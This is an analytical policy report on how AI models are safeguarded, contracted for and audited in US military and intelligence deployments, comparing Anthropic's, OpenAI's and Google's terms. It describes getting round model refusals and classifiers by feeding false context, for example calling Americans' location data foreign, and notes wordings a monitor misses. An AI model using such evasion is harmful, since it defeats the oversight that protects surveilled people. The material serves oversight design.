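| Real-time safeguards | Detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene | Record risk scores that Anthropic cannot read; cannot intervene | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates, and that can refuse prompts |
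| Terms | Full usage policy | Fewer restrictions, but still no mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | All lawful purposes, with limits tied to existing law and policy |

Another option is to require agencies to apply for changes to the content filters, as Microsoft does with Azure Government customers. The application makes an agency explain why it needs fewer restrictions and gives Microsoft a record of who asked.

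### Can software recognise a forbidden use?

Dario Amodei wrote in his leaked memorandum, quoted by The Decoder, that safeguards like OpenAI's were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use.

He argued that a model lacks the context needed to distinguish forbidden uses from allowed ones. That context includes whether a person will review its answer before anyone acts on it, whether the data it is analysing come from Americans or foreigners, and whether customers handed the data over willingly. He added that refusals are unreliable and that users can often get round them simply by giving the model false information about the data.

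In the example above, the analyst could describe the location records as belonging to foreign suspects. The request would then look like a routine foreign intelligence task to both the model and a classifier. The prohibitions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons are especially vulnerable to this, because whether a request violates them depends on facts outside the prompt. A request for instructions to make nerve gas is easier to judge, because most of what is wrong with it is in the text itself.

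Amodei's argument is strongest against a classifier that reads one prompt at a time. Looking at many requests together can reveal more. If images arrive every few seconds all night and coordinates go back just as quickly, a person is probably not checking each answer. Cleared developer staff can also ask a unit what it is doing. OpenAI planned to have such staff "in the loop", but it did not explain how much of the traffic they would read or whether they could stop anything themselves.

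The argument also counts against Anthropic's own trained refusals, and it does not show that a contract works better. A contract can forbid mass surveillance however an analyst words the request, but someone still has to discover the breach. OpenAI's safeguards can act on a request, but without information about its purpose. Anthropic's terms do cover the purpose, which the company cannot observe. To address both problems, a developer would want clear prohibitions and someone inside the enclave with the access and independence to check that they are followed.

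The memo is partisan. The court dates it to 27 February, the day before OpenAI published its description of the safety stack, so Amodei was probably judging the general idea more than the details. Several people who had broadly sympathised with Anthropic criticised the memo, and Amodei apologised for it in early March, as Fortune (2026) reported. His technical points are still worth taking seriously because anyone can check them against how models work.

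Part of the memo concerned Palantir, which had offered both AI companies a classifier that would supposedly block certain applications. Amodei believed Palantir saw the companies' problem as unhappy employees and offered the classifier to placate them. A person with knowledge of OpenAI's plans said the company was not working with Palantir on its Pentagon projects. If a contractor ran the classifier, it would have little incentive to block requests from an agency that pays it, and the developer would have trouble checking whether it ever did.

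### What a buyer can ask about the safeguards

An agency also needs to know what a supplier has added to the model, because a filter or system prompt could change its answers without users realising. Since December 2025, American agencies have had standard questions to ask about this, although the government introduced them for a different reason.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires the large language models agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, implemented the order in Memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum directs agencies to request at least four things whenever they invite offers for a language model: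 the acceptable use policy, documents describing the model and its testing, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad outputs.

For some uses an agency may want to know more. It can then ask about:

- the system prompts, especially how they tell the model to respond when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory
- the types of output that safety filters restrict
- training steps that affect factual accuracy, and any training done outside the United States
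- changes made to comply with another government's regulations
- the results and methods of the supplier's bias tests
- tools that let the agency add its own instructions or filters.

If the supplier did not develop the model, the agency can also ask what the supplier has added to control the model's output, including classifiers, system prompts and fine-tuning. This helps when the contracting chain is long, because a refusal might come from the developer's training or from a filter that a contractor installed. Agencies must also request information about models inside larger products. Vought acknowledged that a supplier further from the developer will often know less, and that the agency then depends on the developer's willingness to help.

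Under the memorandum, agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights where practicable, and their additional requests should concern truthfulness and neutrality. An agency that wants to know how often a model refuses legitimate work, or how it handles targeting requests, may need to ask on some other basis. The memorandum also does not require an agency or contractor to tell the developer that it has given the developer's model a new system prompt.

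Hickok (2026) criticised OMB for allowing suppliers to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies should add the requirements to those contracts where practicable, at the latest before they use an option to extend one. They can request the supplier's own bias tests, among other evidence, but a supplier has an interest in choosing tests that it passes. An agency with access to the model can run its own tests, which would be a better check if it has the staff.

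### The exemption for national security systems

M-26-04 applies however an agency deploys a model, so running the model on a separate network does not by itself exempt the agency. But it does not apply to national security systems, a legal category that includes systems used for intelligence activities, for command and control of military forces, or as an integral part of a weapon. For those systems, OMB only encourages agencies to follow the rules as far as practicable. M-26-04 therefore does not require the buyer to ask about safeguards in many of the deployments where the developer sees least.

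Officials have to determine which systems count as national security systems. The Department of Energy's (2026) instructions on M-26-04 include a federal guideline for identifying them in the list of references. An unclassified office chatbot and a model that helps intelligence analysts may fall under different rules even if they come from the same developer.

For the exempt systems, Vought pointed agencies to other policies, including the Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI and its directive on autonomous weapons. Less than a month later, Hegseth ordered a review to bring all the department's AI guidance into line with his January memorandum. He also banned models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers, and told officials to make benchmarks for "model objectivity" a primary criterion for buying models. A commentator quoted by R Street Institute asked what objectivity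 means when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends targets. Such cases may have no agreed right answer to test against.

On 20 October 2026 John Tenaglia, who heads the Pentagon's contracting policy office, issued guidance on applying M-26-04. The guidance has three attachments, according to The Vanguard USA, which relied on the trade publication DefenseScoop because it could not open the document. One attachment helps the office that needs the model decide what information to require. The other two supply standard language for inviting offers and for the contract. DefenseScoop did not report how the guidance treats national security systems, so it is unclear how far the guidance applies to classified networks.

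Contractors may have to provide the basic documents listed in M-26-04, and officials can ask about training, content moderation and other controls if the intended use calls for it. Contractors have 15 business days to respond to written notice of an apparent violation, according to MeriTalk. Compliance is meant to be a material term of the contract, which gives the department grounds to act if a contractor refuses to correct a problem. Military departments and agencies may tailor the language to each purchase, and the guidance sets no department-wide deadline for adopting it. Lyskawa (2026) reported that officials could apply the guidance's broad wording unevenly and that it could deter smaller contractors from competing.

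The 15-day rule would be hard to follow in a segregated deployment. The contractor must respond to the notice, but the developer cannot look up the prompt or reproduce the conversation from its own logs. Whoever runs the enclave may be able to fix a faulty filter or system prompt quickly, but if the fault lies in the model's training, a developer such as Anthropic would have to train a replacement and wait for the Pentagon to test it. On a classified network, the agency would first have to decide whether anyone at the developer has the clearance to read the answer that prompted the notice.

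## Writing the terms of use

Once the agency and the developer agree on what to install, they have to write down what the agency may do with it. The wording matters more on an isolated network than on a public service, because the developer may have no other way to limit use. There are three main ways to draft the terms. An all-lawful-uses clause lets the government use the model for anything the law allows. A named prohibition rules out a particular use whether or not it is legal. A hybrid allows all lawful uses but cites particular laws and policies as limits.

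Only parts of these contracts are public. A court has described Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon, OpenAI has published extracts it chose, and reporters have relayed parts of Google's classified contract.

### The Pentagon's all-lawful-uses rule

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the all-lawful-uses clause the Pentagon's standard. His memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026) gave the under secretary in charge of acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

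Hegseth gave no wording for the clause and did not say who decides whether a use is lawful. In practice the department's own lawyers would usually decide, since courts rarely get to review secret programmes.

Hegseth gave his reasons elsewhere in the memorandum, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably a model does what people intend. He also set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The board is meant to speed up work such as testing and contracting, and Hegseth did not say whether it could waive weapons policy. Still, the difference between statute and policy matters for an all-lawful-uses clause, because a use that breaks only an internal directive may still be lawful, and the Pentagon can change its directives without asking Congress.

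In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) published a fuller text of such a clause in its proposed standard terms for AI systems that agencies buy through it. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the supplier would have granted an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use the system for any lawful government purpose, and the clause would have overridden the supplier's terms of service. If the licence really was irrevocable, a supplier could not have withdrawn it after discovering misuse.

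GSA also wrote that the system "must not refuse" to produce an output or analysis because of the supplier's discretionary policies. The supplier would not have had to retrain the model or alter its weights, so a refusal that came from the model's training could have stayed. But the supplier would presumably have had to switch off a filter that enforced its own red lines.

GSA's June draft dropped both the earlier licence and the ban on refusals, the law firm Jenner & Block reported. The draft instead limited the government's licence to the work defined in each contract and to commercially available features. The final clause took effect on 19 October and still overrides any conflicting supplier terms, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

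The final clause is mainly about protecting government data, but it shows how a buyer can extend its terms to everyone in a long contracting chain. The main contractor must pass the clause on to subcontractors that develop, deploy or operate the model, and must report a material violation within 72 hours. A developer at the far end of the chain similarly needs each company between it and the agency to pass on the developer's prohibitions towards the agency and report breaches back.

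### Anthropic's exceptions and prohibitions

Anthropic starts from the usage policy that applies to all its customers and negotiates exceptions for governments. When it first announced these exceptions, it gave examples of foreign intelligence work it would allow, including combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activity.

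The company's criteria for granting an exception are in Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026). It may adapt its restrictions to an agency's mission and legal authorities if it judges that the remaining restrictions and safeguards deal adequately with the potential harms. It considers:

- how suitable the model is for the proposed use
- the agency's legal authorities
- how willing the agency is to keep talking to Anthropic
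- the safeguards against misuse and mistakes
- how much independent and democratic oversight the agency is under.

Only the first of these is mainly about the model. The last requires Anthropic to judge whether a government agency has good enough overseers, which officials would normally expect a legislature or court to decide. It also gives Anthropic a reason to treat two agencies differently when they want the same model for the same task.

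The published criteria are a poor guide to what the Pentagon's contractors agreed to. Anthropic wrote that its bans on designing or using weapons, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations remain in place. It also wrote that exceptions apply only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a grade on its own scale of how dangerous a model could be. But by January 2026 the Pentagon-specific policy allowed offensive cyber operations. This may not contradict the published criteria, because Anthropic may not count lawful military hacking as "malicious" and mentions foreign intelligence analysis only as an example of what it might permit. Still, someone who relied on the public page would underestimate what the Pentagon could do.

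In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing the department, its contractors and its subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

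In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explained the company's concern about fully autonomous weapons, which he described as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate selecting and engaging targets. He was also concerned about surveillance in which AI assembles scattered data into a comprehensive picture of a person's life, "automatically and at massive scale". He did not say how many people an agency has to watch before surveillance counts as "mass".

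A named prohibition has the advantage of not depending on the law. If Congress legalised some form of mass surveillance, a contract that bans mass surveillance by name would still forbid it. The drawback is that the prohibition relies on a short label, and the parties can disagree about what it covers.

### OpenAI's hybrid and its qualifiers

OpenAI published extracts from its contract on 28 February 2026 to show how it would protect its red lines on surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions. *OpenAI Reaches Classified AI Deployment Deal With DOW* (Smith, 2026) quotes Sam Altman as writing that the department "agrees with these principles". The contract first allows "all lawful purposes" and then adds limits, but their qualifiers make them narrower than the red lines.

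The contract forbids using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of the three requires human control over a particular weapon, the clause does not apply to it. The clause also covers only independent direction, so the Pentagon could argue that it allows a model to recommend targets to an officer, even if the officer approves every recommendation within seconds. The ban on high-stakes decisions is similarly limited to decisions that already need a person's approval under the same authorities.

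The February text rules out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". "U.S. persons" is a legal term that includes citizens and permanent residents. Nearly every government programme has some constraint, such as a limit on how long staff can keep data, so very little monitoring is literally unconstrained. "Private information" may also exclude anything that a data broker sells openly. The extracts forbid use for domestic law enforcement, except as permitted by law.

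OpenAI and the Pentagon added two sentences on 2 March. Under the new wording, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The department also understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". This closes the apparent gap for purchased data. Because the new wording omits "mass", the ban could cover surveillance of a single American, which Anthropic's prohibition does not cover.

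The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" make the ban depend on what the user meant to do. A qualifier like this is hard to avoid, since anyone who works on foreign intelligence will sometimes come across Americans by accident. But showing a breach then requires evidence of the user's purpose, and most of that evidence would be inside the closed network.

The new sentence opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which could mean either that the parties are banning domestic surveillance altogether, in keeping with the laws they list, or that they are banning it only to the extent that those laws do. The first reading fits the text better because the text mentions purchased data. Officials can already buy much of this data legally, so the mention would achieve very little if the ban went no further than existing law.

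OpenAI also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. That would be an important limit, but it does not appear in the clauses OpenAI quoted. Unless it is elsewhere in the contract, it is a promise that a later official could set aside more easily than a contract term.

The Pentagon must already obey the law, but when a contract clause repeats a law, breaking that law while using the model also breaches the contract. OpenAI says it could then terminate the contract. OpenAI also claims that the contract protects against changes in the law.

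### Does OpenAI's contract hold the law still?

In its own list of questions and answers, OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so use of its systems must stay within the current standards even if the government changes the law or Pentagon policy. Parties to a contract can agree to follow a text as it stood on a certain date, even if a legislature later repeals it.

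The published clauses mostly don't fix the law as of a particular date. They cite the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, but those years are part of the laws' names. Congress has amended both many times, and no one would suppose that the Pentagon had agreed to follow the 1978 text. Executive Order 12333, which governs the intelligence agencies, is cited without a date. That is an important omission because a president can amend the order alone. The contract also refers to "applicable" law and directives, which would ordinarily mean whichever ones apply when someone uses the model.

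The one exception is the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which the contract cites with its date, 25 January 2023. But that date is in a sentence about verifying and testing autonomous systems. The restriction on directing weapons is in the previous sentence, which gives no date and sets the limit at whatever law, regulation or policy "requires", in the present tense. If the Pentagon rewrote its directive to require less human control, OpenAI could argue that the 2023 testing rules still applied, but it would have a weaker case for applying the old rules on human control.

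OpenAI called these extracts "the relevant language", so the full contract may contain a clause that fixes every reference as of the date of signing. But such a clause would have been the best answer to the question OpenAI had posed, and OpenAI did not quote one. Judging by the published text, OpenAI's claim holds for one testing requirement and is doubtful for everything else.

The parties could easily close this gap by writing that all cited laws and policies apply "as in force on the date of this agreement", and that stricter later rules apply as well. The contract would still carry over any gaps in the law as it stood in February 2026.

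### Google's contract and the May agreements

In late April 2026 Google amended an existing Pentagon contract to make Gemini available on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The details are classified, and the public information comes from a report in The Information. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* attributes the account of the restrictions to an anonymous source within the company, so that account is weaker evidence than the text OpenAI published.

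According to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, the parties agreed that Gemini is not meant for, and "should not be used for", domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Lawyers normally write "shall not" or "will not" to create a duty, as OpenAI's did, while "should not" reads more like advice. The contract also doesn't appear to define "appropriate", and it is unclear whether the phrase about human oversight applies only to weapons or also to mass surveillance. If it applies to both, surveillance would be acceptable as long as someone supervised it.

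Google also has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Together, these terms seem to leave Google with little recourse against a use that is lawful but goes against the agreed intention. Tom's Hardware reported that Google must help modify its safety settings and filters when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it has full discretion over its own.

Even less is known about the agreements that the Pentagon announced in May with eight companies. Fortune (2026) reported that NVIDIA, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted terms similar to Google's, as OpenAI and xAI had already done. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* also described the language of these deals as similar to Google's. Neither article quoted the contracts. OpenAI and Google both accepted "any lawful use" under terms with quite different limits, so the phrase alone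 does not show what NVIDIA, Microsoft or Amazon agreed to.

### The same hard cases under each draft

The drafts are easiest to compare on borderline cases. The table is based on good-faith readings of the terms and does not cover whether anyone would discover a breach.

| Case | All-lawful-uses clause | Anthropic's two prohibitions | OpenAI's published clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing purchased location data on Americans | Allowed if buying and analysing it is legal | Forbidden if it amounts to mass surveillance | Forbidden if the aim is to track Americans |
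| A weapon that selects targets after one human approval | Allowed unless a law forbids it | Probably forbidden | Forbidden only if law or policy requires more human control |
| Foreign intelligence that sweeps in citizens' messages | Allowed within surveillance law | Allowed, unless analysts use it to watch Americans in bulk | Allowed if nobody intends to watch Americans |
| An urgent request for an exception | Not needed for a lawful use | Anthropic has to agree | Not needed if the Pentagon can change the policy that forbids the use |

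Suppose an agency buys location records for a million phones in an American city and asks a model who regularly visits a certain mosque. Amodei wrote that the government can currently buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant. If that holds for this purchase, an all-lawful-uses clause allows the analysis. Anthropic's prohibition and OpenAI's wording of 2 March almost certainly forbid it.

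The answers change if the agency uses the same data to follow one suspected spy who is an American citizen. Anthropic's terms would probably allow this, since it is hardly mass surveillance. OpenAI's terms, read literally, would forbid it because the agency is deliberately tracking a U.S. person. If the agency is looking for a foreign agent's phone and only incidentally processes Americans' records, OpenAI's terms probably allow it too. An agency that expects to do such work would want the contract to state whether a warrant changes what is allowed.

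In the weapons case, an officer approves a two-hour drone patrol over a ten-kilometre square, during which software built on the model chooses and attacks vehicles. The Pentagon could tell Anthropic that a person was in the loop, since the officer approved the patrol and set its limits. Anthropic could reply that nobody approved any of the targets, and that it meant to exclude automated target selection. Amodei's definition supports both sides, because it refers both to removing people "entirely" and to automating the selection of targets.

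Under OpenAI's contract, the answer would depend on how the Pentagon reads its own weapons directive. If one approval satisfies the directive, the clause does not forbid the patrol. Google's reported wording is better in that it expressly mentions target selection, but it allows this with "appropriate" human oversight, and the Pentagon would presumably argue that an approval at the start is appropriate. To settle this, a contract would have to specify whether a person must approve each target, each attack or only each mission.

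For the third case, suppose military intelligence staff collect the messages of an armed group abroad, and some of the people writing to it are Americans. All three drafts allow the staff to summarise the messages for information about the group. Anthropic's policy expressly permits foreign intelligence analysis, and OpenAI's prohibits only intentional surveillance of Americans. If the staff later search the same messages for everything a particular American wrote, their purpose has changed, and OpenAI's clause would apply. Anthropic's clause would apply only if they did this to many people. An all-lawful-uses clause would allow any search that surveillance law permits.

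This case is difficult for contract drafters because the forbidden and permitted uses involve the same data. A rule about what staff may collect would not help, but the parties could require a new authorisation and a record of the reason before anyone searches by an American's name.

In the last case, a base is under attack from crewed aircraft, and its commander wants the model to choose targets faster than people can approve them. The commander only has to ask a military lawyer if the contract has an all-lawful-uses clause, but someone has to call the developer if it has a named prohibition. The possibility of having to make that call became one of the Pentagon's main complaints. Emil Michael declared in court that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call "in real time" for an exception to a red line.

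Michael took this as a claim to an "approval role" in military decisions. But a supplier that offers to consider exceptions is also more flexible than one that refuses them. The district court found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policy. It is still reasonable to worry that a commander under attack might have to wait for a company's executives to respond.

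OpenAI's contract would let the Pentagon relax the rule on its own, if the rule is only Pentagon policy and the contract does not lock in its current wording. The commander might still have to call OpenAI, because its classifiers could block the request and its engineers would then have to change them. With Claude Gov, the commander could breach the contract and use the model without calling Anthropic or delaying the operation, unless the model itself refused.

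Negotiating emergency exceptions in advance would be better. A contract could let a senior official suspend a prohibition for 48 hours in defined circumstances, such as an attack on American forces, and require a written explanation afterwards to the developer or a third party with security clearance. Officials would then not need to call the developer during the emergency. The developer would have to accept that officials might abuse this power, and that it would learn of the abuse only later.

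### The argument for government discretion

The Pentagon's case for all-lawful-uses terms rests on three premises:

1. Elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military acts, because they answer to the public.
2. Existing law already forbids the abuses that developers fear.
3. A military at war cannot let a supplier veto its decisions.

Anthropic accepts most of the first premise. Amodei wrote that the Department of War, "not private companies", makes military decisions. The best reply is that officials agree to any restriction in a contract, and if they dislike one, they can refuse to sign and buy another model. The public also has little chance to hold anyone accountable for a secret use. That is a reason for more oversight, but not necessarily by a company, since its managers answer to even fewer people than a defence secretary does.

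The second premise is weaker. Purchased location data is a clear counterexample if Amodei is right that the practice he fears is legal. The Pentagon told OpenAI that it considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and was not planning to use the models for it. If so, an explicit prohibition should restrict it little, and in March it accepted one from OpenAI. A government lawyer could answer that a vague prohibition would still deter lawful work, because cautious staff who don't know where "mass" begins will avoid anything near it. This objection is a better argument for drafting prohibitions precisely than for having none.

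On the third premise, Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had other suppliers and that they would never hold "any veto power" over it. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations or tried to limit the use of its technology case by case. A rule agreed in advance is different from a veto because the customer knows about it and can plan around it, as a military can when a manufacturer certifies a missile only for certain temperatures.

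The reply is convincing when limits are clear and few. It is less convincing when a commander relies on several models, each with its own list of forbidden uses, or when a prohibition is ambiguous and the developer expects to interpret it. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, relying on Reuters, reports that in September the majority of the D.C. Circuit accepted the Pentagon's argument that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the court that balancing the risks of new technology was the defense secretary's responsibility. The ruling gives the secretary room to insist on his terms, but the court was deciding whether he could exclude a supplier, not whether those terms were wise.

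### The argument for developer limits

Anthropic's first argument is that a developer knows more than the customer about where its model fails, because it trains and tests the model. In an email to the Pentagon on 15 January 2026, Amodei based the company's proposals on its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The company believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably.

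The Pentagon can respond that it tests each model too, and that it knows far more than Anthropic about combat. And if Anthropic knows of a weakness in its model, that seems to be a reason for a warning more than a ban. Doctors, for instance, are allowed to prescribe a drug for a use that its maker never tested. Anthropic's best answer is that a warning is easy to ignore under pressure, and that the people harmed by a mistake, who may be civilians, had no chance to weigh the warning.

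Two judges on the D.C. Circuit panel raised a related worry at the hearing. Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", and Katsas said that it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They treated this as a reason the Pentagon might distrust the supplier, but it is at least as good a reason to keep the model away from decisions about whom to kill.

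The argument from knowledge supports the prohibition on autonomous weapons better than the one on mass surveillance. It would no longer apply to weapons if models became reliable enough. Amodei accepts this, since he wrote that fully autonomous weapons may one day prove critical to national defence. A contract could therefore attach a review date or a set of tests to the weapons prohibition. With mass surveillance, the greater danger is that the model works well. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended, but fixing that fault would not remove the company's main objection.

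For surveillance, Anthropic relies more on the premise that the law predates the technology. An agency could always buy scattered records, but it would have needed a large staff to turn them into a profile of every resident of a city. A model removes that practical limit while the legal rules stay the same. This is a strong point, and Amodei noted that such purchases have already drawn bipartisan opposition in Congress.

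However, even if a law is out of date, a company may not be the right body to correct it. Legislators can debate a rule in public and apply it to everyone, while developers will each fill gaps in the law differently. The developer can answer that it is not making law, since its prohibition covers only its own product. It could also agree to drop the prohibition once Congress has regulated the practice.

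The remaining premise is that a company may decline a sale. Both sides accept this up to a point. Amodei wrote that it was the department's prerogative to choose contractors who shared its vision, and the district court held that the department was free to select its AI supplier. A refusal can also be limited to particular uses. While its dispute with the Pentagon continued, Anthropic announced a new agreement with GSA on 27 October 2026 that covers federal civilian agencies, among others, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*.

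A developer's freedom to decline is least attractive to a government when the developer has no good competitor, or when its model is already built into military systems that would take months to change. An agency can protect itself by settling the terms before it integrates the model. If a competitor accepts a contract the developer turned down, the developer has kept its own model out of a use it considers wrong, but the use may still go ahead with the competitor's model.

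## Recording and auditing use inside a closed network

Someone has to detect violations of the terms of use. In a closed network, the logs that could show them belong to the agency or the host, and much of their content may be secret. An auditor there needs a complete record of how people used the model and enough independence to object to that use.

### Who could see the record

| Overseer | What it can see | How more could reach it without exposing secrets |
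|---|---|---|
| Agency | Prompts, answers and logs, if it keeps them | Its compliance staff could read the logs without asking the unit concerned |
| Host | How much each account uses, stores and pays; content only if its terms and clearances allow | Cleared employees could review flagged requests inside the enclave |
| Developer | Nothing in Claude Gov's case; by its own account, OpenAI sees what its classifiers and cleared staff see | Alerts for cleared staff; totals that the agency has checked for secrets |
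| Inspector general | Most agency records, on request | Auditors could work inside the enclave |
| Legislature | What agencies, companies and whistleblowers tell it | Closed briefings for committees; compulsory notices of incidents |
| Public | Court filings, official statements and leaks | Published totals; audit reports with the secrets removed |

The people who can see the most of how a model is used often have little reason to complain about it. A unit's supervisors can read every prompt, but they may have ordered the use in question, and the host earns money from the agency. Journalists don't have these ties, but they can see almost nothing inside the network.

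A developer without records can ask its business partners how its model is being used, but it risks appearing to interfere. An Anthropic executive made a comment to a software vendor that supports military operations. Emil Michael took it as questioning the use of Claude in an operation and cited it in arguing that Anthropic was a security risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the record did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, ethics or something else. Dario Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use. A routine report required by the contract would give a developer this information without that risk.

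### Logs

Every other check depends on a log of what users did. For an audit, each entry should contain the time, the user, the model version, the system prompt, the request and the answer. A case number or stated reason also helps, because an auditor can then compare the request with the investigation it was supposedly for.

Agents make auditing harder. An analyst might type "update the files on this group", and the model might then run 4,000 database searches on its own. A log of prompts would show one request. The searches might appear only in the database's log, which another contractor may control, so an auditor would need both logs.

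A good log shows that a particular account sent a request and received an answer, but not what the analyst did after printing the answer or copying it into another system. The analyst supplies the stated reason for the request, and the log can't confirm it.

Someone who runs the enclave could delete an embarrassing entry. Engineers can make this detectable with a hash chain. A hash is a short code computed from data, like the checksums staff use to verify imported software. Each log entry includes the hash of the previous entry, so altering or removing an earlier entry breaks the chain from that point on. Once a day, an officer can send the latest hash to an outside body, such as the inspector general. The hash is a few dozen characters long and reveals nothing useful about the prompts. Auditors can later recompute the chain from the log and compare it with the hashes they received.

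If the hashes match, nobody has changed the entries since the officer sent them. But the log may have been incomplete from the start. An administrator who switched off logging for an afternoon would leave a valid chain with no entries for those hours.

### Hardware attestation

Attestation is a procedure by which a processor proves what software it has loaded, so it can reveal whether the logging program was present.

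1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the processor, where the owner is not supposed to be able to read it.
2. When the machine starts, the processor computes hashes of the software it loads. These can cover the model's weights, the classifier and the logging program.
3. An outside verifier sends a random number, so that the machine cannot reuse an old report.
4. The processor signs the hashes together with the random number.
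5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software that the parties approved.

If everything matches, a genuine processor has loaded the approved model and the approved logging program. If that program has no off switch, an administrator cannot disable logging without changing the hashes. If the network is air-gapped, an officer has to carry the random number in and the signed report out. The report is small and always has the same format, so a security officer can inspect it before it leaves. It might still reveal how many machines the agency runs.

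Attestation cannot show why someone asked a question. Two machines running the same software would produce identical hashes even if one was summarising foreign newspapers and the other was compiling files on American protesters.

It also covers only the machines that take part. Someone could copy the weights to a server that sends no reports, and the verifier would not know that anything was missing. Confidential computing makes copying harder, but it helps less when only the operators have access to the hardware.

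### The cost of reading alerts

Once a log is reliable, someone has to read it. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each request can read 48 in an eight-hour shift, so a busy agency needs a classifier to choose which ones to review. OpenAI claimed that running its own classifiers would let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". The value of such a system depends heavily on its error rates, which OpenAI did not give.

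Suppose a network handles a million requests a day, which is less than one for each person who had used GenAI.mil by July 2026. If 20 of these requests are real violations, and the monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other requests, it produces 18 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Reviewing all 1,018 at ten minutes each takes about 170 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts. To do this every day of the week, the agency would need about 30 full-time reviewers, all cleared to read whatever the prompts contain.

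| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | All alerts | Share that are real | Daily review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,018 | 2% | 170 hours (21 shifts) |
| 0.01% | 100 | 118 | 15% | 20 hours (2.5 shifts) |
| 0.001% | 10 | 28 | 64% | 5 hours (less than one shift) |

If the false-alarm rate falls tenfold, the review workload falls by almost nine-tenths. Review quality should also improve, since people who find one real violation in every 57 alerts are likely to start skimming. Improving the catch rate hardly affects the workload, because catching every violation would add only two alerts a day. The monitor described here misses those two violations whatever the false-alarm rate.

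An agency that can't spare 30 people could review a random tenth of the alerts. If all 18 true alerts came from one forbidden programme, reviewers would have about an 85% chance of picking at least one on a given day, and would almost certainly pick one within a week. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find sustained abuse, but it would probably miss an isolated case, such as an analyst who looks up a former spouse once.

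These figures assume that the monitor's mistakes are independent. If a unit discovers a wording that the classifier doesn't recognise, it can use that wording every time, and the monitor may miss all 20 violations.

The agency also has to measure the monitor's catch rate, which it can do by planting forbidden requests among the real ones and counting how many the monitor flags. If the monitor flags 90 out of 100, the true rate for requests of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%. The test gives little evidence of how well the monitor catches violations that the testers didn't think of.

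### Harmless requests that add up

The calculation also assumes that a reviewer who opens a request can recognise a violation. With domestic surveillance this is often impossible, because the forbidden use is a pattern across many requests. Suppose that over three weeks several analysts ask a model to:

- match a phone's advertising identifier to a name and address
- list the places where the phone usually spends the night
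- find other phones that are often in the same places
- estimate how likely each owner is to join a protest
- add the results to a file on each person
- suggest which 50 people to investigate first.

A security officer investigating a threat to a military base might make most of these requests. If the analysts make them about everyone who attended a demonstration, that is mass surveillance. A reviewer who sees only the second request can't tell whether it is part of a threat investigation or mass surveillance.

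The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June as S. 4656, breaks surveillance down in much the same way. It would generally bar the Pentagon from using AI on information about Americans in the United States for purposes such as:

- identifying a person across datasets
- mapping a person's habits or associations
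- giving a person a risk score
- keeping a file or watchlist on a person.

It has exceptions, for example when the person consents or when analysts are assessing a "specific, credible, and articulable threat" to the department's staff or facilities.

A program can count these steps far more easily than it can recognise "mass surveillance". It could count how many Americans each account looks up in a week, how many files it adds to, and how many of its searches have their own case number. If an account runs 100 searches under 100 case numbers, the work may be routine, but an auditor should review 5,000 searches under a single number. Whether an exception applies still depends on facts outside the log, such as whether the threat to the base was real.

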